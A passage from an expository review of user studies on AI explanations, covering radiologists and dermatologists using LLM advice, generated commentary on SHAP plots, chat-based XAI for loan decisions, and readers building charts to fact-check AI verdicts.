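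Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and the researchers conclude that expertise protected them. But without help, the physicians had named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Switching from one wrong diagnosis to another would not have lowered it.

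A comparison with medical students on the same task is better evidence, because the students relied on the AI more. In Zewe's article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion. The physicians' protection may also depend on making their own diagnosis first. When they saw the AI's suggestion before answering, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points with text. This was the largest rise for any format.

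Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found more benefit from text. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI scan. The radiologists received either no advice or advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Those given step-by-step explanations were 12.2 points more accurate than those without advice and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

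The step-by-step text did not seem to make errors more persuasive. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the step-by-step text and 30.6% with the short answer. With a list of five possible diagnoses and a reason for each, they adopted the wrong top choice 80.0% of the time. Unlike in the X-ray study, they followed the advice about as often whether or not the explanation was correct.

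Part of the benefit may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a short answer. The step-by-step group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this, but the difference was not significant in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. The radiologists were also specialists who could check the reasoning against facts in the written case descriptions.

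Specialists can still accept a wrong answer when the evidence for it looks good. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer alone, then showed them an AI's answers with cited sources. Among physicians who had been right when the AI was wrong, 23 of 25 kept their answer if they thought no source supported the AI, compared with 8 of 23 if they thought a source did. This resembles the misleading X-ray cases, with a source in place of an accurate description. However, the physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the AI, and someone already persuaded by an answer may be more inclined to see support for it.

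Evidence from medicine more broadly is also mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, covers 13 studies of whether explanations improved medical decisions made with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

### Scores for explanations of images the reader cannot see

A heat map doesn't help people who can't check an explanation against the image, such as blind people who ask an AI about a photograph. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing two automatic scores instead.

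In their example, someone asks what time of day a photograph shows, with morning, noon, afternoon and dawn as options. The model answers "noon", because there is a clock on a building and the shadows suggest that the sun is at its peak. The right answer is "afternoon". The software scores the explanation as follows:

1. *Visual fidelity* is the share of the described details that are really in the image. One model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a clock, and another answers them by looking at the image. Half of the answers are yes, so the score is 0.50.
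2. *Contrastiveness* measures how well the explanation rules out the other options. The software hides the answer words in the explanation, then estimates how strongly the rest supports each option. It gives 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and almost nothing for the others. The score is 0.98/(0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) ≈ 0.57. It is low because the explanation mentions the clock but never says what time it shows.
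3. Multiplying the scores gives about 0.29, a warning that the answer may be wrong.

Visual fidelity is similar to what the radiologists rated and has the same weakness: every detail in an explanation can be true when the answer is wrong. Contrastiveness might catch some of these cases. For example, an explanation that cites a pale patch as evidence of pneumonia would score low if the patch also fits a partly collapsed lung. He and colleagues did not test medical images, so this is only a possibility.

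They tested the scores with people who saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the image. Each condition had 30 participants for each of two sets of questions. On a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, showing people the product of the two scores raised accuracy by 11.1 points, and cut over-reliance by 15.4 points and under-reliance by 5.3. These figures leave out answers of "unsure", so they don't show how often people felt able to decide.

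A random number did not help in the same way, so just having a score does not explain the benefit. People did about as well when the researchers labelled the same number "AI confidence", which suggests they followed the number without thinking much about what it measured. How closely the scores tracked the model's accuracy explained about 60% of the variation in how well people did.

He and colleagues also replaced the numbers with text, such as a list of the details that the software had and had not confirmed. The text worked slightly better than a number for visual fidelity but worse for contrastiveness.

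The method depends on a second model that has access to the image. Experts checked a sample of its yes-or-no answers and found 95.0% correct, but users have no way to notice the errors. If the second model is good enough to check the details, it could perhaps answer the original question itself, and the study did not compare the scores with this simpler approach. The participants were sighted people recruited online, so the scores still need testing with blind users.

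## Generated commentary added to charts of model behaviour

The heat maps on the X-rays are one kind of chart that shows what influenced a model's prediction. Managers, auditors and other people without technical training now use such charts and often find them hard to read, so some designers have a language model explain them.

The prediction usually comes from a separate, simpler model. The prediction may be false, the chart may misrepresent how the model made it, and the commentary may misdescribe the chart. Comparing the commentary with the chart is a direct test of only the last of these errors.

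### How a SHAP plot divides up a prediction

One of the most widely used methods for making these charts is SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It works out how much each input raised or lowered a single prediction. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the rule that makes the results easy to draw:

prediction = base value + sum of the SHAP values

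The base value is the model's average prediction. Take an invented loan applicant, loosely based on one in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* by Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026). A model estimates the risk that this person will not repay:

| | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Base value | 30% |
| Loan lasts 48 months | +25 points |
| Little money in current account | +20 points |
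| Good credit history | −5 points |
| Prediction | 70% |

A SHAP plot usually shows these effects as bars, with the longest at the top. The bars point one way for inputs that raised the risk and the other way for inputs that lowered it.

The effect of one input can depend on the others, so SHAP averages each input's effect over every order in which the model could receive them. Suppose the long loan alone raises the risk from 30% to 50%, the low balance alone raises it to 45%, and the two together raise it to 75%. The loan length adds 20 points if it comes before the balance and 30 if it comes after, for an average of 25. The balance adds 15 or 25 points, for an average of 20. The credit history takes off 5 points in any order.

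These numbers are easy to misread. Without the loan length, the prediction would be 45% − 5% = 40%, a fall of 30 points rather than the 25 shown on the plot. SHAP values also describe only the model, so the plot would look just as tidy if the model had learned from faulty records.

Even trained professionals may need a chart's basic terms explained. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of heart specialists and other health workers, one clinician said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Most participants found the SHAP plot intuitive after a brief explanation.

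### What a commentary adds and what it can get wrong

A commentary on the invented plot might read, "The length of your loan counted most against you, followed by your low balance. Your credit history helped a little." Commentary can also add context that isn't on the plot. For the real applicant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the 48-month loan was far longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. It could make this comparison because Van den Bulck and colleagues had put the average in the prompt.

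*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes software that looks for three kinds of mistake in such texts:

- the wrong sign, such as "your credit history counted against you";
- the wrong rank, such as "your low balance mattered most";
- the wrong value, such as "your 36-month loan".

A careful reader can find all three by looking at the plot, if it prints the inputs' values. But the reader can't use the plot to spot a false average for approved applicants, or to check advice such as "ask for a shorter loan and the bank will approve it".

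Language models may also make a strange chart sound sensible. In *How good is my story?* (2024), researchers gave language models deliberately altered SHAP tables. For predictions about students' results, the models' commentaries contradicted the altered table most often on the number of classes a student had failed before. The researchers think the models were correcting claims that seemed unreasonable, such as past failures improving a student's prospects. But if a prediction model had really learned such a relationship, its SHAP plot would be a good place to notice it, and a commentary that reversed the sign would hide the fault.

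Some social groups may get worse commentaries than others. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. Certain input values prompted plausible but false statements, and those values were more common in some groups. When the prompt disclosed attributes such as sex or race, the models also gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively. Using a more accurate language model solved the problem of false statements, and withholding the attributes mostly solved the problem of unequal explanations and descriptions.

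### Seven charts with and without words

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested how commentary changes people's opinion of a model. They recruited 128 people online and showed them seven charts from published work, covering five explanation methods. The models behind the charts predicted things such as credit risk, heart attacks, demand for rental bikes and faulty circuit boards.

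Each person saw all seven charts twice, once with a commentary by GPT-5.6 Sol underneath and once without. Half saw the full set without commentary first, and half saw it with commentary first. The commentary explained the model's purpose, the type of chart, how to read it and what it showed in this case, then gave an analogy and a practical use. No links connected its phrases to parts of the chart.

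After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

| Average rating | Chart only | Chart and commentary | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

With the commentary, perceived understanding rose significantly for all seven charts, and perceived trust did so for six. The typical participant's change was 0.14 points on both scales, much smaller than the average and equivalent to raising one of seven ratings by one point. About a quarter of participants reported less understanding with the commentary, and a fifth reported less trust.

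In an earlier sample, 63 people saw the same charts with text by GPT-4o, and the gains were similar, at 0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust. So the result is unlikely to be due to chance or specific to one language model, though it might not hold for other charts.

People who seldom used explainable AI tools gained more on both scales. They may have needed more help, but frequent users also gave higher ratings overall, leaving less room to improve on a five-point scale. The share who said they used such tools at least weekly, 59%, is surprisingly high for an online sample, so some may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots. People who often used AI in daily life gained more trust than those who used it less.

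It isn't clear how much of the commentary people read. The commentary about the circuit board was roughly 200 words long, which would take most people more than half a minute to read. Yet half the participants spent less than 15 seconds on that page, including the time spent on ratings. The chart on that page had the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53. Across all the charts, the median time per page rose only from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds with commentary, and people whose perceived understanding rose more tended to spend slightly less extra time.

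Some people may have skimmed the headings and found the one sentence they needed. Others may have felt better informed just because an explanation was there. In the earlier sample, the median time rose from 21.4 to 41.1 seconds, so those participants probably read more of the text.

### Did understanding produce the trust?

Truss and colleagues used a *mediation analysis* to test whether the commentary increased trust by increasing perceived understanding. They calculated how much each person's ratings of trust and understanding changed. On average, the commentary raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points. For each extra point of perceived understanding a person gained, their trust tended to rise by another 0.68 points. Multiplying these two numbers gives an *indirect effect* of 0.24 (interval 0.12 to 0.38), which is nearly all of the gain in trust.

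This shows that the two ratings moved together, but not that understanding caused trust, because the researchers varied the commentary and not people's understanding. For example, a fluent text might please half the readers, who raise both ratings by one point, while the other half change neither. Both averages would rise by 0.5, and each reader's trust rating would change by as much as their understanding rating. The analysis would then attribute the whole gain in trust to understanding, even though nobody had understood anything new. Trust might also raise the understanding ratings, if people who trust a model are more willing to say they understand it.

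Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the commentary may have created an illusion of understanding. They did not test what participants had learned, for example by asking which input lowered the predicted risk. Other evidence suggests that commentary can improve actual understanding. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) report in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* that, in an earlier study by Martens and colleagues, people understood a model's reasoning much better with stories based on SHAP values than with the raw SHAP output, but the stories did not affect whether they agreed with the model.

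### Whether the extra trust was deserved

Participants in the study by Truss and colleagues never had to judge whether a prediction was correct. The researchers do not report whether any of the predictions were wrong. Three of the seven charts showed a model's general behaviour rather than a single prediction, but the question about trust still referred to one.

The researchers tried to keep errors out of the commentaries and planted none. They compared texts from six language models with reference answers and chose the model that made the fewest mistakes. The commentary was therefore probably accurate, so the results don't show whether people would notice a reversed sign.

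The study included no known errors, so it can't show whether the added trust was deserved. Trust may have risen as much for bad predictions as for good ones, which would leave people no better at judging which ones to trust.

The instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol may have encouraged trust, because the researchers told it to end by saying how the chart helps users and to mention any improvements in accuracy found in the original study. The circuit-board commentary, for example, said that heat maps had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. Such figures can't explain the whole effect, because trust still rose by 0.22 when the researchers left out all three charts whose commentary mentioned performance. But the other four commentaries followed the same instructions, so they may also have encouraged trust.

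The gain in trust is also less certain than the gain in perceived understanding. People who see a chart both with and without commentary can guess what the researchers are comparing. In the first half of the session, when each person had seen only one version, commentary still raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points, but trust was only 0.10 points higher (interval −0.13 to 0.32), so commentary may have had no effect on trust. This comparison is less precise because it uses half the data, but it is closer to ordinary use, where people see only one version.

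Truss and colleagues recommend that designers of high-stakes systems also measure comprehension, error detection and reliance. Marusich and colleagues measured reliance, though without a chart of the model's behaviour. They asked 320 people to predict students' results or adults' incomes from a short table of facts, with help from GPT-4o. The model was right roughly 70% of the time. Adding a neutrally worded explanation made people follow the model's predictions more often but did not make their own predictions more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, as with the written explanations of X-rays.

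Lukassen and colleagues added commentary to SHAP values, but tested it on language models instead of people. The models had to estimate the error in a forecast of household electricity use. They were right 41.7% of the time when given the SHAP values and the forecasting model's performance figures, and 39.2% when also given a commentary. This suggests that the commentary added no useful information, though people might benefit more than language models from having numbers put into words.

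### A chat assistant compared with a dashboard

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested explanations of an AI's predictions on 306 people, who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first judged each applicant without the AI, then saw its prediction, had to decide whether it was right, and could change their answer. The AI was right about seven applicants and wrong about three. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct final decision.

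There were five groups of 61 or 62 people:

- *Prediction only* gave no explanation.
- *Dashboard* had a tab for each of five explanation methods, including a SHAP plot and a tool for changing an applicant's details to see how the prediction changed.
- *Scripted chat* offered the same methods through a conversation with fixed choices.
- *Guided chat* also pointed people to the inputs they had said were important.
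- *GPT-4 chat* let people type any question, chose a suitable method and explained the result in its own words.

| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Guided chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Acceptance rate | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Wrong predictions rejected (calculated) | 30% | 15% | 13% | 15% | 7% |
| Right predictions accepted (calculated) | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
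| Average minutes taken | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The calculated rows use the same formula as for the news articles about threatened animals. People with explanations accepted more predictions of both kinds, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with the GPT-4 chat took almost three times as long as people with no explanation and caught about a quarter as many errors.

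He and colleagues also looked at cases where someone's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. People kept their right answer 57% of the time with no explanation, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 chat, and the differences between these three groups were statistically significant. When the person was wrong and the AI was right, people switched to the right answer 35% of the time with no explanation and 60% with the scripted chat, the only type of explanation that did significantly better than no explanation.

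Participants' trust ratings were a poor guide to how often they accepted wrong predictions. People with the dashboard or either of the simpler chats rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people with no explanation did, but not as significantly more reliable. People with the GPT-4 chat accepted the most wrong predictions, yet their ratings on all the trust scales were slightly lower than those of the other groups with explanations, though not significantly so. Across participants, those who found the explanations more useful were less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong.

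He and colleagues measured understanding through ratings and by asking people which three inputs mattered most to their decision. They compared these choices with the SHAP ranking. The choices of people with the GPT-4 chat matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations. The test is imperfect because someone may understand what the AI relied on and still think other inputs matter more. They write in the abstract that a chat can improve understanding and trust compared with a dashboard, but they found no significant advantage for either.

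A likely reason explanations didn't help is that a SHAP plot, like the highlighted words in the biographies, shows what influenced the AI, not whether the AI is right. The AI was also highly confident in two of the three wrong predictions. With so few errors, the detection rates depend heavily on which applicants the researchers chose.

The comparison between the dashboard and the GPT-4 chat comes closest to showing what generated words add to a chart, but He et al. added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, so its participants may have differed from those in the other groups. The chat also differed from the dashboard in more than wording, because people could ask for its opinion, and some typed questions such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?"

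Conversation may work better in other settings. Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which answering people's questions after a fixed explanation improved their comprehension, trust and decisions made with the AI. A more direct test of the kind of commentary Truss and colleagues studied would give everyone the same SHAP plot, add text for half of them, and include wrong predictions and commentaries with reversed signs.

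## Readers who build their own charts to check an AI's verdict

In most linked displays, a designer or a model chooses the chart, and the reader only decides where to point. Readers can also draw their own chart from the source data. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) watched people do this with FYI, a browser extension that opens a panel next to an online article. The reader uploads the data behind the article, then checks the article's claims with any of four tools. Two of the tools use GPT-4.1, and the other two use no AI.

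### One claim in four tools

Thinh and colleagues wrote an article about the film industry from a table of 1,724 films and planted six claims in it. One began with a correct statistic, that dramas had the highest average rating on the film website IMDb. It went on to conclude that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, and the researchers labelled it misleading. A reader might take this claim through the tools as follows (the steps are an illustration, not a record of anyone's session):

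1. *Auto Check* does everything itself. The model rewrites the claim so that it makes sense alone, then writes and runs code, here probably to average the ratings for each genre. It draws a chart and gives a verdict with a confidence level and a short justification. Since dramas do come top, it may well answer "verified".
2. *AI Chat* takes questions. The reader could ask whether a high average rating means that people prefer dramas, and the model could run more calculations or search the web. This helps only if the reader thinks of the question.
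3. *Table Explorer* shows the raw data. The reader can sort the films by rating or show only the dramas, but the table doesn't calculate averages.
4. *Chart Builder* starts empty. The reader drags "genre" to one axis and "IMDb rating" to the other, then chooses bars and "average". The bar for drama is the tallest.

The reader then marks the claim as verified, misleading or unverifiable, rates their confidence from 1 to 7, and ranks the tools by how much they helped.

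### How 22 people used the tools

Thinh and colleagues asked 22 people to spend about 30 minutes checking whatever claims they liked, using the tools in any order and thinking aloud. The participants investigated 156 claims, including many the researchers hadn't planted, and gave verdicts on 133.

| Tool | Share of claims it was used on | Share of verdicts where it ranked as most helpful |
|---|---|---|
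| Chart Builder | 67.3% | 30.1% |
| AI Chat | 58.3% | 35.3% |
| Auto Check | 57.7% | 22.6% |
| Table Explorer | 28.8% | 12.0% |

In 55 instances, people opened Chart Builder after Auto Check had finished. Thinh and colleagues describe charts as the main way participants checked the AI's conclusions. But people ranked one of the two AI tools as most helpful for 58% of verdicts, which makes this less clear.

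Nine participants usually started with the AI and then confirmed its answer by hand. Six started by hand and used the AI later, and four did both at once. Many changed their approach during the session. One participant gave up on Auto Check after a single wrong verdict and then relied mainly on charts.

People's choice of tool also depended on the type of claim. According to an earlier draft by Thinh and colleagues, they tended to look up single values in the table and to chart averages and trends. For correlations, they often had AI Chat calculate the result and then drew a chart to confirm it. Nearly half rated the table the least useful tool, mainly because it couldn't calculate averages or totals.

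These figures probably overstate how often ordinary readers would draw a chart. The participants had just spent 20 minutes learning the tools, and checking claims was their whole task. They all had degrees, often in subjects such as computer science or data science, and rated their experience with data visualisation at 5.68 out of 7 on average.

### Right and wrong verdicts

For 79 verdicts on the planted claims, Thinh and colleagues could compare their own label with both Auto Check's answer and the participant's.

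| Researchers' label | Verdicts | Auto Check agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Unverifiable | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 79 | 56 (71%) | 60 (76%) |

Someone who marked every claim as verified would have agreed with the researchers 57% of the time. Participants did better than that, but they beat Auto Check by only four verdicts, which could easily be due to chance. Participants and Auto Check both did well on true claims and poorly on misleading ones. Participants recognised about half of the misleading claims, and most of their mistakes came from the one about dramas.

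The film data could neither prove nor disprove the unverifiable claim, but Auto Check always called it verified or misleading. Three of the five people in the comparison recognized that the data was insufficient. This is encouraging, but five people are far too few to establish that people are better at this than the AI.

The 76% includes cases where the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how well people caught the AI's errors. The table does limit how many they could have caught. Auto Check was wrong about misleading claims 17 times. Participants were right about misleading claims 15 times, and Auto Check was also right in at most 12 of those cases, so participants corrected between 3 and 15 of its 17 errors. The same reasoning for all three kinds of claim gives 6 to 19 corrections out of 23 errors, or 26% to 83%, so the table doesn't show whether participants corrected most of the AI's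 errors.

We can't tell whether Auto Check's verdicts influenced participants, because nobody was assigned to work without it. Across 88 claims, Auto Check called 70 verified and 17 misleading, while participants called 63 verified and 20 misleading. People who had never seen the AI's verdicts might have produced similar totals, since most of the claims were true and fairly easy to confirm.

Participants were confident in their verdicts, averaging 6.35 out of 7 overall and 6.6 when they marked a claim "verified". People who missed a misleading claim mostly marked it "verified", so they were probably confident in their mistakes, although these averages combine right and wrong verdicts. Confidence was lowest, at 4.8, when people called a claim unverifiable.

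The study also used a single article with only two misleading claims, so the 29 verdicts on them are weak evidence about misleading claims in general. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a current one might do better on the claim about dramas. Participants knew the researchers were interested in how they worked, not in whether they were right, which may have made some less careful.

### Why a chart of one's own is a more independent check

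A chart is most useful for checking an answer when a mistake in the answer wouldn't also affect the chart. Charts made by the model that wrote the answer often don't meet this condition. For example, in *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people with no training in data visualisation to make charts with ChatGPT. Two of them got almost identical line charts of film budgets and revenues over time, but with opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted yearly averages in one and yearly totals in the other.

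Two accurate charts of the same data can support opposite conclusions. Suppose an industry makes 10 films in one year at an average cost of £50 million, and 20 films ten years later at an average of £40 million. The average has fallen by a fifth, while the total has risen from £500 million to £800 million. If ChatGPT writes that budgets are rising and adds a chart of the totals, a reader may never learn that a chart of the averages would also be reasonable and would show budgets falling.

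In Chart Builder, the reader has to choose between "average" and "total", so the choice is at least visible. The reader also decides which films to include. When Lee and colleagues gave the same requests to Claude, its charts sometimes left out films or cars, with no note that they were missing.

People may also question a chart less when they didn't have to make any of these decisions. In 60 sessions with ChatGPT, Lee and colleagues counted only three attempts to verify the data, even though eight of the 20 participants had expressed doubts about ChatGPT's output. Participants tended to act only when something looked wrong. ChatGPT never identified any of its 42 unusable or barely usable charts as a problem.

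A chart that readers build themselves is only partly independent of the AI's verdict. In FYI, the reader and the AI use the same table, so an error in the table affects both. A reader who has already seen Auto Check's verdict and chart may also just redraw that chart. Lee and colleagues recommend giving people a second view of the data that software calculates separately, but they warn that agreement between the two views doesn't show that either is correct.

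Some FYI participants relied heavily on whether the tools gave matching results. One said that if both AI tools gave the same answer it was probably right, and that if their own chart matched too, it was "100% correct". But both AI tools used GPT-4.1, so they could easily make the same mistake. For the claim about dramas, all the tools could give the same average ratings and the conclusion could still be wrong.

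No one has tested whether charts that readers build themselves work better than charts they are given. Everyone in the FYI study could use both Chart Builder and Auto Check's ready-made charts, and Thinh and colleagues don't compare how accurate people's verdicts were with and without a chart of their own.

### When the data are right and the inference is wrong

Drawing the obvious chart for the claim about dramas makes the claim look better supported, because the bar for drama is the tallest. Ten of the 22 participants tended to stop once a chart seemed to settle the matter. One said they could confidently say they had verified a claim if "the chart already supports or dismisses the claim". Stopping there works for a claim about average ratings but not for one about what audiences prefer, since people who rate dramas have usually chosen to watch them and may not be typical.

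A chart that showed every film as a dot, instead of averaging them, could have raised doubts. The ratings of dramas and other films would probably overlap a great deal, which would make "universally" hard to defend. The table also listed each film's worldwide earnings, so the reader could check whether dramas earned the most. But a reader will draw these charts only after noticing that the claim has a second part. Fifteen participants broke claims into parts or discussed statistical problems such as correlation and causation, and one remarked that "there are two claims within the claim". More people might notice if software separated the statistic from the conclusion before anyone drew a chart.

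Misleading material often contains bad inferences from good data. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorted the faults in 700 real examples of text and charts that used data to make an argument. Errors about cause and effect were the most common. In one example, a chart shows crop yields and carbon dioxide emissions rising together, and the text credits the emissions for the higher yields without mentioning irrigation, fertiliser or better seeds. Redrawing the chart from the same figures would not by itself reveal the error, because both lines would still rise.

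Fu and colleagues chose many of their examples from claims that fact-checkers had rated false or only partly true, and from websites known for disputing scientific findings. The mix may differ in text that a language model writes. Still, *ChartCheck* (2023), a paper on checking claims about charts, cites an earlier study that similarly found that people who mislead with charts do so more often through faulty arguments than faulty design.

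Likewise, the manager would need weather records, and probably sales from other cold springs, to judge whether cold weather reduced sales in the northern shops.

### Broken charts and charts that are too hard to make

Auto Check often produced charts that were broken or had the wrong scale. Participants tended to ignore these charts and trust the written conclusion. This was partly reasonable, because the code that tests a claim runs before the chart appears, so the calculation can be right even if the chart is faulty. But a reader who ignores the chart loses one way to check the text, and might miss a sign that the AI misread the data.

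People paid more attention to inconsistent numbers. One participant got different correlations from Auto Check and AI Chat and asked, "why are the numbers not consistent?" Differences like this quickly reduced trust, even when both numbers supported the same conclusion. Others trusted the AI more when they could follow its work, and one read through the code AI Chat had written.

One participant found drawing charts "too much of a mental task" and, according to the paper's text, avoided Chart Builder entirely, although the usage figures show that all 22 participants used it at least once. Thinh and colleagues note that such readers must rely on AI tools they trust less. The participants had a lot of experience with data, so this problem is likely to be much more common among the general public.

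Having the AI suggest a chart, as Thinh and colleagues propose, would make the task easier but take away some of the independence that makes a self-made chart valuable. As a compromise, the software might offer several charts, for example of the average, the total and the individual films, and let the reader choose.

### How practitioners check a model's charts

People who make charts for a living don't necessarily redraw them to check a model's work. Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Analysis*, interviewed 18 visualisation practitioners from eight countries in September and October 2025. Nearly all of them used language models to help design charts, and most said they didn't fully trust the results. They described these checks, among others:

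| Check | People who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Looking for visible errors | 8 |
| Checking a few data points | 5 |
| Checking summary statistics, such as the highest and lowest values | 5 |
| Running the model's code | 4 |
| Comparing the output with the raw data | 3 |
| Asking the same model or another one to check | 3 |
| Reading the code | 2 |

The most common check is to look for visible errors, which works when the result is plainly odd. One practitioner asked a model to shade certain American states on a map, and it missed one. When asked to add the missing state, the model also shaded the whole eastern seaboard, and later the Canadian provinces. Another practitioner worried more about code that runs but groups the data incorrectly, because the output "looks pretty much fine, but then it's slightly wrong". Checking the highest and lowest values might also miss such a mistake, because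 those values can be correct even when the groups are wrong.

Seven interviewees in *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) complained that AI-generated charts look convincing but are hard to verify. One praised the charts' style but added that "data fidelity is a big issue".

The counts from Spivak and colleagues are at best a rough guide to what practitioners do every day, because they cover only what people mentioned in interviews of about half an hour. A practitioner who forgot to mention a check may still use it. We also can't tell from the interviews how many errors each check catches. Experience doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors, as the experts who trusted LinkQ's wrong answers showed.

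Chat tools often return a finished chart without its code, and some of the practitioners work in Excel or Tableau and couldn't read the code anyway. They could rebuild the chart in those programs, much as FYI's users did in Chart Builder. But 14 of the 18 said that language models made them more efficient, and rebuilding every chart would use up much of the time they saved.
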